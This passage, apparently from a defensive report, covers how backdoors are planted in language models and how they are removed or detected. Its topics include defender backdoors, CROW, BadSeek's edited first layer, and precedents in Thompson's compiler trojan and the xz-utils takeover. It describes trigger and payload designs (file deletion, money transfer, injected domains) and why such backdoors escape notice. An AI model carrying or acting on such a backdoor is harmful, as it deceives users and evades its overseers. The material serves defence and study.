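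*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar success with preference training, which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. Poisoned refusal training had planted the backdoor in models with up to 8 billion parameters. After clean preference training for harmlessness, answers with and without the trigger received similar safety scores, so the backdoor no longer had a visible effect.

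This approach is harder to apply to coding models. A company could train against a common flaw, such as unsafe database queries, by supplying many examples of safe queries, but it can't do this for a command or domain it has never seen.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender can also plant a backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the attacker's backdoor disappears with it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model that they tested as a tool-using agent. The triggers included a city, a range of network addresses and the language of the request. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money.

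In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's. In the rest, the attacker's backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger now produced the defender's payload. Huang and colleagues then trained the model to behave normally on inputs containing the defender's trigger. The attacker's backdoor then succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

They also planted two to four backdoors in the same model. In the best-known result, the defender already knew one of the attacker's triggers, and training that backdoor away also reduced the others to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases (87%). A real defender would rarely know a trigger, though one might find it in the logs of an attack. When the defender instead used a backdoor of its own, 19 of the attacker's 21 backdoors fell below 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

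The tests may also have been unusually favourable, because the attacker's and defender's backdoors were so similar. In the training recordings for both, the model announced that it had detected a trigger and then did a fixed task. Training the model to ignore one such announcement might well affect the others. An attacker's backdoor could work quite differently. The experiments also cover only one model.

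Some trace of the attacker's trigger could also remain. Huang and colleagues examined one treated model with a method that estimates which words an internal state makes more likely. The model completed the user's task without the harmful action, but words connected with the old trigger still ranked among the ten most likely in some layers. Such a trace does no damage by itself, though it might make the backdoor easier to restore.

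### CROW

CROW requires neither a trigger nor a guess at the payload. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a clean model's hidden state usually changes smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger causes a sudden jump in a backdoored one. They measure the jumps as

L = average over layers *l* ≥ 2 and tokens *t* of [ 1 − cos( *h*(*l*, *t*), *h*(*l* − 1, *t*) ) ]

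where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the hidden state for token *t* after layer *l*. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction, so smooth changes give a low L. The method alters the numbers that enter the model slightly, in the way that most increases L, to imitate the disturbance from an unknown trigger. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce

ordinary penalty on clean text + α × L on the altered input

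where α sets how strongly the training favours smoothness.

CROW used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one A100 graphics card. The payload was a harmless line of code in the tests on two versions of CodeLlama, an open coding model. The table compares the attack success rate after CROW with the rates after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples and after quantization, which rounds a model's weights to make it smaller.

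| Model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | Quantization | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 63.4% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 73.0% | 9.9% | 73.5% | 3.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning was already effective here, but CROW's advantage was much larger for backdoors that made a chat model refuse harmless requests. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, those backdoors succeeded 66% of the time on average after ordinary fine-tuning and 5% after CROW.

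A user would also have to choose α without being able to check the result. In one test, the backdoor still worked 19.6% of the time after CROW, and Min and colleagues reduced this to below 3% by raising α. They could tell that α needed raising because they knew the trigger and could measure how often it worked. They tested only backdoors from poisoned training data, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about CROW might design a backdoor that causes smaller jumps.

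### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the defender knows about the backdoor. Someone who knows the trigger can train the model to respond normally to it, and someone who knows the payload can train the model not to produce it. A company that fine-tunes on its own work knows neither, so whether the backdoor is removed depends on how much that work happens to overlap with it.

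Whether a backdoor survives further training also depends on how the attacker installed it. Whether the clean examples use the same weights as the backdoor seems to matter more than how many weights the attacker changed. Souly and colleagues suggest that their GPT-3.5 backdoor was easy to weaken partly because OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights. The number of weights can't be the whole explanation, since Lazarus changes far fewer and ordinary training may hardly change them. A backdoor from pretraining can also survive, as Hu and colleagues found with their command.

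The difference in payload may explain why that command survived clean training while the rule to comply with harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' study did not. Safety training contains many examples of refusing harmful requests but few, if any, that teach a model not to run an ordinary-looking setup script.

All these studies tried the trigger after further training to check whether the backdoor was gone. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, and sees normal behaviour whether or not the backdoor remains. Fine-tuning can therefore lower the risk, but the user can't tell by how much.

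### Removing an edit like BadSeek's

A user can get rid of BadSeek's backdoor without training, either by copying the first layer back from Alibaba's original model or by downloading that model instead. Both options remove nothing except the backdoor. Neither is possible when the model's original publisher implanted the backdoor.

Nobody has published a test of whether fine-tuning would remove BadSeek's rule. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) provides the nearest evidence, from edits that change a fact in a model. Fine-tuning erased some of these edits. Training only the edited layers could erase more of them than training every layer, while training only the other layers erased fewer. This suggests concentrating fine-tuning on BadSeek's first layer, but BadSeek's edit is of a different kind, because it changes how the model processes its instructions rather than a fact.

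BadSeek's broad trigger might make the backdoor easier to remove. Qwen's default system prompt is one of the 73 on Shankar's list, so a company that fine-tuned with that prompt would unknowingly train on triggered input. If the company's training examples included web pages or email decisions, they would directly contradict some of the planted instructions.

CROW may be less suitable for BadSeek. Its measure starts by comparing the second layer's output with the first's, so it leaves out what the first layer does to the text. BadSeek's later layers are unaltered and process the planted instruction normally, so there may be no unusual jump between them for CROW to smooth out.

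Quantization is an unreliable substitute for any of these. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested it on backdoors written directly into the weights of models that process images and text. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time after quantization to four bits per weight. In several other cases, quantization stopped the backdoor but also ruined the model, although the unedited versions still worked when quantized.

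### What the user loses by trying

Huang's method lowered the completion rate on ordinary agent tasks by about four percentage points when the final training simply taught the model to carry on with the user's request. The untreated model completed 50% to 69% of those tasks, depending on the type, so the loss is modest but noticeable.

How much CROW harms a model's other abilities is harder to judge. Min and colleagues scored general helpfulness out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. CodeLlama-7B scored 3.00 with the backdoor, 3.95 after CROW, and 4.76 after ordinary fine-tuning. CROW therefore improved the backdoored model's score, but by less than ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of clean examples. MT-Bench doesn't show how well the model still writes code.

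Fine-tuning on clean data can seriously harm a model if the examples are too narrow. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples as a control for their backdoored models. Its score on difficult science questions fell from 84% to 41%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the required format. It also refused 29% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. A company trying to remove a backdoor from a coding model would need examples that cover the work it wants the model to keep doing, and would have to retest the model on that work afterwards.

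## Compiler trojans and the xz-utils backdoor as precedents

Users who can't be sure that further training has removed a backdoor have to trust the model's maker. Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. When Shankar announced BadSeek on Hacker News, commenters compared it with two earlier backdoors. The first was a compiler backdoor that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described in a 1984 paper. The second, discovered in March 2024, was in xz-utils, a set of compression tools for Linux. In both cases, a person could read all the public source code without seeing how the attack worked.

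### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, the machine instructions that a computer runs. People rarely read the executable; they check the source and assume that the compiler translated it faithfully. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how to exploit that assumption with an attack built from two harmless ideas.

A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and that code can include any amount of extra text.

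The other idea is that when a compiler is written in the language it compiles, its executable can retain information that has been removed from the source. The C compiler is a C program, so programmers use the old version to compile the new one. Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for the character with code number 11. He had to write the number 11 into the compiler's source once. After compiling that version, he could replace the number with \v in the source, because the executable now translated \v correctly.

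Thompson then wrote two trojans. The login trojan activates when the compiler compiles the Unix login program, and makes that program accept a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own. Because anyone who glanced at the compiler's source would notice this trojan, he added a compiler trojan, which activates when the compiler compiles its own source and uses the self-copying technique to reinsert both trojans.

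| Step | Source code | Compiler used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson plants the trojans | Compiler source with both trojans | Clean | Compiler with both trojans |
| He removes them from the source | Clean compiler source | Compiler with both trojans | Compiler with both trojans |
| Someone rebuilds the login program | Clean login source | Compiler with both trojans | Login program that accepts Thompson's password |

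The middle step repeats whenever anyone rebuilds the compiler. Recompiling from clean source, the obvious remedy, therefore reproduces the attack.

Thompson tried his compiler trojan on real users, although he never released the compiler to the public. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* reports that a bug made the executable one byte longer each time someone recompiled it. The users noticed and experimented until they broke the self-copying part. Thompson wasn't sure they ever understood what they had found. Cox (2023) reports in *trusting trust code* that Thompson later mailed him the program, and that Cox published it with notes. The published version doesn't grow when recompiled.

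Wheeler also repeats a programmer's account of a similar attack by a former graduate student. The programmer spent 15 days trying to remove a strange message from a program before he suspected the compiler. He and his colleagues then recompiled the compiler from source, and the message came back. The account is an anecdote from a question-and-answer site, but recompiling from source would fail in the same way against Thompson's method.

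### Diverse double-compiling

A simple test for a compiler trojan is to recompile the compiler's source with the compiler itself and check that the new executable is identical to the old one. The corrected version of Thompson's compiler passes because it reinserts both trojans. His original would have failed because each rebuilt copy was a byte longer.

In 1998, Henry Spencer suggested using a second, unrelated compiler. David A. Wheeler turned the suggestion into a full method, with a proof, in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010). Let *s* be the published source of a compiler, A the executable under suspicion, and T the unrelated compiler. Write c(*s*, X) for the executable that results from compiling *s* with X. If A's makers claim that they compiled it with itself, the test is

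stage 1 = c(*s*, T)

stage 2 = c(*s*, stage 1)

Does stage 2 equal A, bit for bit?

Stage 1's machine instructions will differ from A's, because two compilers translate the same source differently. T might also be slow, or produce code for another kind of processor. But stage 1 should still do what *s* specifies, as A does if it contains no trojan. Compiling *s* with stage 1 produces stage 2, and compiling it with a trojan-free A produces A again, so stage 2 and A should be identical.

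Thompson's executable contains two trojans that aren't in *s*. Unless T also inserts them, stage 2 won't contain them and so won't match Thompson's executable. If an older version of the compiler produced A, the tester first compiles that version's source with T.

The proof assumes that T can compile the language the source is written in, and that nothing in T or in the computers used for the test tampers with this particular job. T could contain other malicious code without invalidating the result. The compiler under test must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output.

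These requirements are fairly mild because the defender chooses T. The defender can choose it after the attack, keep the choice secret, or write a simple compiler for the purpose. An attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might use.

If the test passes and the assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to the source. If it fails, at least one assumption is false, which could mean an attack or poor record-keeping. Wheeler found that many organisations can't rebuild their own executables because they didn't record everything that went into them.

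The test replaces the nearly impossible job of reviewing an executable with the ordinary job of reviewing source code. Somebody still has to read the source, because passing the test doesn't show that the source is harmless.

Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. The only use by others that he knows of was on the GNU Mes C compiler. Its developers got identical executables on three Linux distributions, though they used versions of GCC on all three. Wheeler considers this good but limited evidence because the checking systems had much in common.

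### How someone took over xz-utils

Lasse Collin developed xz-utils with some help and maintained it as an unpaid hobby. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, began by making useful contributions. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), also by Cox, Jia Tan sent a first harmless patch on 29 October 2021 and many more after it.

In the spring of 2022, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand the project over to someone else. He replied that his health had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. The complainers' addresses appear almost nowhere else online, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a first release.

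The attack depended on a difference between the repository and the release archive. The repository holds the source code and its change history. For a release, the maintainer packs the source into an archive and usually adds generated build scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra script in the archive looks normal.

Jia Tan put most of the malicious code in the repository, hidden in two compressed files disguised as test data. An altered build script, included only in the release archives for versions 5.6.0 (24 February 2024) and 5.6.1 (9 March), extracted the code and built it into liblzma, the project's compression library. In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin confirms that the files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository.

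The build script also had a condition, much like a model's trigger. It added the malicious code only when building a Debian or RPM package on a common type of Linux machine, so an investigator who built the library by hand would have got a clean copy.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it to load a system library that used liblzma. This let the backdoor take over a step in checking login keys. According to Cox's timeline, the attacker could then run any command on the machine without logging in.

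### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Postgres database developer, noticed that remote logins on a Debian test system were using a lot of processor time. A memory-checking tool was also reporting errors in liblzma. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reports that a refused login took 0.299 seconds before the liblzma update and 0.807 seconds after it. The malicious code spent the extra half second searching tables of the functions in the running program.

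Freund first suspected Debian's package and then traced the problem to the official release. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and the public the next day. Jia Tan had spent two years and four months getting into position to insert the backdoor, which lasted less than five weeks.

Few people had installed the backdoored versions by then. Freund found them mainly in pre-release distributions, and LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* also lists openSUSE's continuously updated edition. According to LWN, Freund apparently discovered the backdoor before anyone could exploit it.

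*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) credits Freund's diligence "and maybe luck" for the discovery. Luck surely played a part, since Jia Tan had already tried to remove the memory errors in version 5.6.1 and had given a false explanation for the change. If the backdoor's search had been faster, Freund might have had no reason to investigate.

Checking signatures didn't help either, because Jia Tan had signed the archives and the signatures were valid. A reproducible build, in which independent people compile the same source and compare the executables, would also have passed if everyone had started from the archive, because all their executables would have contained the same backdoor.

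*How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) summarises Malka's proposal to rebuild the program from independently obtained source and check that the results match bit for bit. This would compare a build from the archive with one from the repository, which did not contain the altered script. The testers would still have to build under the conditions that activated the script, or both results would be clean.

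### Five points of comparison

The table sets the two precedents beside BadSeek and a model whose original publisher planted the backdoor. The last column is hypothetical.

| | Thompson's compiler | xz-utils | BadSeek | Publisher-implanted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the user trusts | The compiler's makers, and the makers of the compilers behind it | The maintainers who publish releases | The person who uploaded the altered copy | The original publisher |
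| Where the malicious part is | Only in the executable | In disguised test files and the archive's build script | In the first layer's weights | Anywhere in the weights, perhaps also in the training data |
| Source to compare | Yes | Yes, in the repository | The clean original weights | Usually nothing |
| Whether others can repeat the build | Yes | Yes | Probably, since Shankar published his code | Rarely |
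| What exposed it | The executable grew, though users may not have learned why | Slow logins and memory errors | Shankar announced it | No known case |

A 2015 attack on iPhone app developers is a closer precedent for BadSeek than either of these. Attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's program for building iPhone apps, and the counterfeit added malicious code to whatever they built. Wheeler cites an estimate of over 4,000 affected apps. As with BadSeek, a genuine version was available, but the victims took a modified copy from someone else.

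The xz case is the closer precedent for a dishonest model publisher, because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer by the time the backdoor was released. It also suggests how an outsider could gain a trusted position at a model developer, by doing good work for years as an employee or a data supplier. But anyone could have compared the xz archive with the repository, whereas most open-weight models come without the training data needed for a similar check.

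Thompson's trojan can persist because rebuilding a compiler normally requires an older compiler, which can pass the trojan on. By contrast, a developer can train a new model from scratch on clean data without using the old one, so the new model doesn't inherit the backdoor. However, developers often use an old model to write or select training examples for a new one. Syros and colleagues, for example, trained their small agents on recordings of a much larger model. Whether a backdoor would pass to the new model this way depends on whether its payload gets into those examples.

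Both precedents also had side effects that somebody could notice without understanding the attack. A backdoor in a model's weights may have fewer. The software performs the same number of calculations whatever the weights are, so BadSeek's altered layer takes no longer to run than Alibaba's original, and its file is no bigger. There would be no clue like the half-second delay Freund noticed until the payload appeared, when a command that contacts a strange server could show up in a log.

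### Whether weights are worse than executables

One reader of sshh12's thread thought backdoored models were "far worse" than Thompson's compiler, because they are more of a black box and have no straightforward remedy. Semgrep argues in more detail that an organisation can always reverse engineer the executable of a conventional program it doubts, working out what it does from the machine instructions, but that nobody can yet do this reliably with a model.

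The xz case supports Semgrep's account of what happens once someone is suspicious. Freund isn't a security researcher or a reverse engineer, but he could trace the running program to the point where it branched into the malicious code. Another developer extracted that code as a separate file. Patient analysis can usually reveal what such code does because machine instructions have fixed meanings. Individual weights don't, so finding BadSeek's altered layer would not reveal the planted instruction.

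Semgrep overstates how much protection reverse engineering gives in practice. It is slow, and few people try it without a reason. Freund published his warning before he knew exactly what the backdoor checked for. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), Cox observes that even with open-source systems, "approximately no one checks" that the executables match the source. Thompson's users and Freund both began investigating after noticing an odd symptom. Weights are harder to inspect than executables for someone who already suspects a backdoor, but the difference is much smaller for ordinary users, who inspect neither.

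A reader of Schneier's blog objected to calling such models open source, arguing that the weights are the machine code. On this view, the source would be the training data and training program. The correction is useful because publishing weights is closer to giving away an executable than to sharing source code.

One argument against the claim that models are worse is that the user of a coding model gets source code, while the victim of Thompson's compiler gets an executable that nobody will read. Another reader of sshh12's thread argued that people who use language models are at least "somewhat forced" to audit the code, and that unread third-party packages are far riskier. BadSeek's demonstration partly supports this, because someone spotted the script tag within a day.

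The strength of the reply depends on how the model is used. It is strong when a short web page contains an unfamiliar domain, but weak when code lacks a safety check, an omission most developers overlooked when researchers tested them. It fails when an agent runs a command before anyone has read it. It also fails for BadSeek's email filter, because the single-word output leaves nothing to audit.

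Readable output also has no single correct version to compare it with. Wheeler's test can check for an exact match because a C program determines what its executable should do, but many different pieces of code could correctly fulfill a request for a login page.

### Repeating a training run

The closest equivalent of a reproducible build would be for the publisher to release everything that went into the model, so that others could train it again. In outline,

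θ = Train(data, program, settings, random seed)

If an independent laboratory followed the published recipe and got exactly the same weights θ, the publisher could not have added anything outside that recipe. A post-training edit like Lazarus or a secret batch of poisoned examples would show up as a mismatch in the weights. Only one laboratory would need to repeat the training, because everyone else could compare checksums, but they would have to trust that laboratory, or several that had done the same.

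Cost is one obstacle. Compiling a compiler twice costs almost nothing, but pretraining Qwen2.5-Coder-7B again would cost roughly $1 million in rented computing, and larger models would cost more.

The other obstacle is that training is rarely deterministic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Then

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00  but  1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

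Graphics cards split large sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can change from run to run, which can slightly change the result. Each training step starts from the previous step's result, so these tiny differences accumulate over many thousands of steps. A reader of sshh12's thread listed other sources of variation, including different hardware, failures in the cluster and driver updates. He doubted that anyone could exactly reproduce a model that took weeks to train, but he had no measurements to support this.

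Nondeterminism may be more of an engineering problem than a permanent barrier. Compilers also run on hardware with unpredictable timing, and Wheeler points out that developers write them so that the timing doesn't affect the output. Training software can likewise force a fixed order of addition, though this usually slows training. The publisher would have to plan for deterministic training from the start and keep complete records.

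An approximate match would be much weaker evidence. A tester would have to accept any weights within some distance ε of the repeated run:

‖ θ(published) − θ(repeated) ‖ ≤ ε

If ε is large enough to allow for benign variation, a small edit might fit inside it. Lazarus, for example, changed only seven neurons in one model. Comparing the two models' answers instead would help only if the tester happened to use the trigger.

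A laboratory could save money by repeating only part of the training run, if the publisher released checkpoints along the way. If the run were divided into 100 equal segments and the publisher had cheated in one, repeating ten chosen at random would cost about $100,000 for a model like Qwen's and would have a 10% chance of catching the cheating. The laboratory should always repeat the last segment, because a late edit would be there.

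Checking a model by repeating its training is much more practical for models that someone has fine-tuned and uploaded again. BadSeek's training cost about 30 cents. A site that hosts models could ask uploaders for their training examples and code, and repeat the training from the original weights. An uploader in Shankar's position would have to submit either data full of his own domain name or false data that didn't reproduce the uploaded weights. Repeating the fine-tuning wouldn't expose a backdoor already in the original model.

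### Models with published data

Some developers publish their training data. Another reader of sshh12's thread thought this would become the only way to confirm that nobody had hijacked a model. Publication alone isn't enough, because a dishonest publisher could release clean data alongside weights trained on something else, and nobody would know unless they repeated the training.

Even repeating the training exactly would not detect poison in the published data, because the independent laboratory would train on the same poisoned documents and get the same backdoor, just as everyone who built xz from the archive got the same library. Wheeler's method has the same limit, which he addresses by having people read the source. A compiler's source is short enough to read, but one person would need some 31,000 years of continuous reading to get through 5.5 trillion tokens of training data, at 250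 words a minute and about three-quarters of a word per token.

Programs can search the data much faster if the investigator knows what to look for. If a model kept producing a strange domain, a search could find every document that mentioned it and perhaps show where those documents came from. This would be strong evidence about how the backdoor got in, though not about who put it there. A search is much less useful before the investigator has such a clue, particularly for a common flaw such as a missing check.

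Many publishers also have a legal reason to keep their data private. The reader who doubted exact reproduction added that copyright law could make publishing the data too risky.

### Comparing independently trained models

A team could give each request to two models from unrelated developers and compare the code. This resembles N-version programming, in which several groups write the same program independently and a majority vote decides the output. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. If F₁ and F₂ are failures of two versions on the same input, independence means

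P(F₂ | F₁) = P(F₂)

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recounts that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with a million inputs. They found that when one program failed, another was more likely than usual to fail as well, perhaps because some parts of the task were hard for all the programmers.

Wheeler argues that this result doesn't undermine his test. He only has to compare compilers on one input, the source code in question, and two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same trojan by accident. The same argument applies to a payload like BadSeek's. An unrelated model would be unlikely to add Shankar's domain to a web page, so its output would differ noticeably from BadSeek's.

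The argument doesn't apply to common mistakes. If the second model omits a certain safety check 20% of the time, the comparison misses about a fifth of the cases in which the first model omits it because of a backdoor. An attacker can increase that share by choosing a mistake that most models make. Models without backdoors also write different code for the same request, so a team can't treat every difference as a sign of a backdoor. It would have to compare specific features, such as outside addresses, packages, commands and the results of security tests.

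The advantage of comparing models over repeating the training is that a team can do it on its real work. Any trigger that is going to affect the team will appear in that work, so nobody has to guess what it is. A suspicious difference is a reason to reject the code and investigate the model, but it doesn't prove that the publisher planted anything. Agreement on one request doesn't rule out a backdoor that another request could trigger.

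### Signatures and provenance records

A signature shows that weights are authentic, but this proves little when the signer is the attacker, as with the xz archives. An honest publisher could also sign a backdoor if someone coerced one of its developers or an intruder controlled a developer's laptop. Both possibilities appear in a warning that Wheeler quotes from the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system.

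A provenance record is a signed statement of which data, training program and earlier model went into a checkpoint, and who carried out each step. It therefore covers more than a signature on the weights. One reader of sshh12's thread suggested that developers sign the weights and their source data as a pair. The record can contain a checksum of the data, so the publisher doesn't have to reveal the data.

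The record proves what the publisher claimed, and a trusted timestamp can prove when. Neither proves the claim is true, because a dishonest publisher can sign a checksum of clean data and train on something else. To test the claim, somebody would need to repeat or observe the training. This is why Semgrep wants independent auditors who can validate the data, filtering and training.

Even an untested record somewhat constrains a dishonest publisher. If investigators later found a backdoor, they could demand the data that matched the checksum. The publisher could not substitute a cleaned-up version, because its checksum would differ. It could refuse or say it had lost the data, but either answer would be awkward to explain.

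Records would be more immediately useful when the publisher is honest but someone later in the chain is not. Casper and colleagues note that the many stages of developing an open-weight model make it harder to determine who is accountable for harm. If everyone who fine-tuned or compressed a model signed a record of the model they started from, investigators could find the first backdoored checkpoint and trace every model derived from it.
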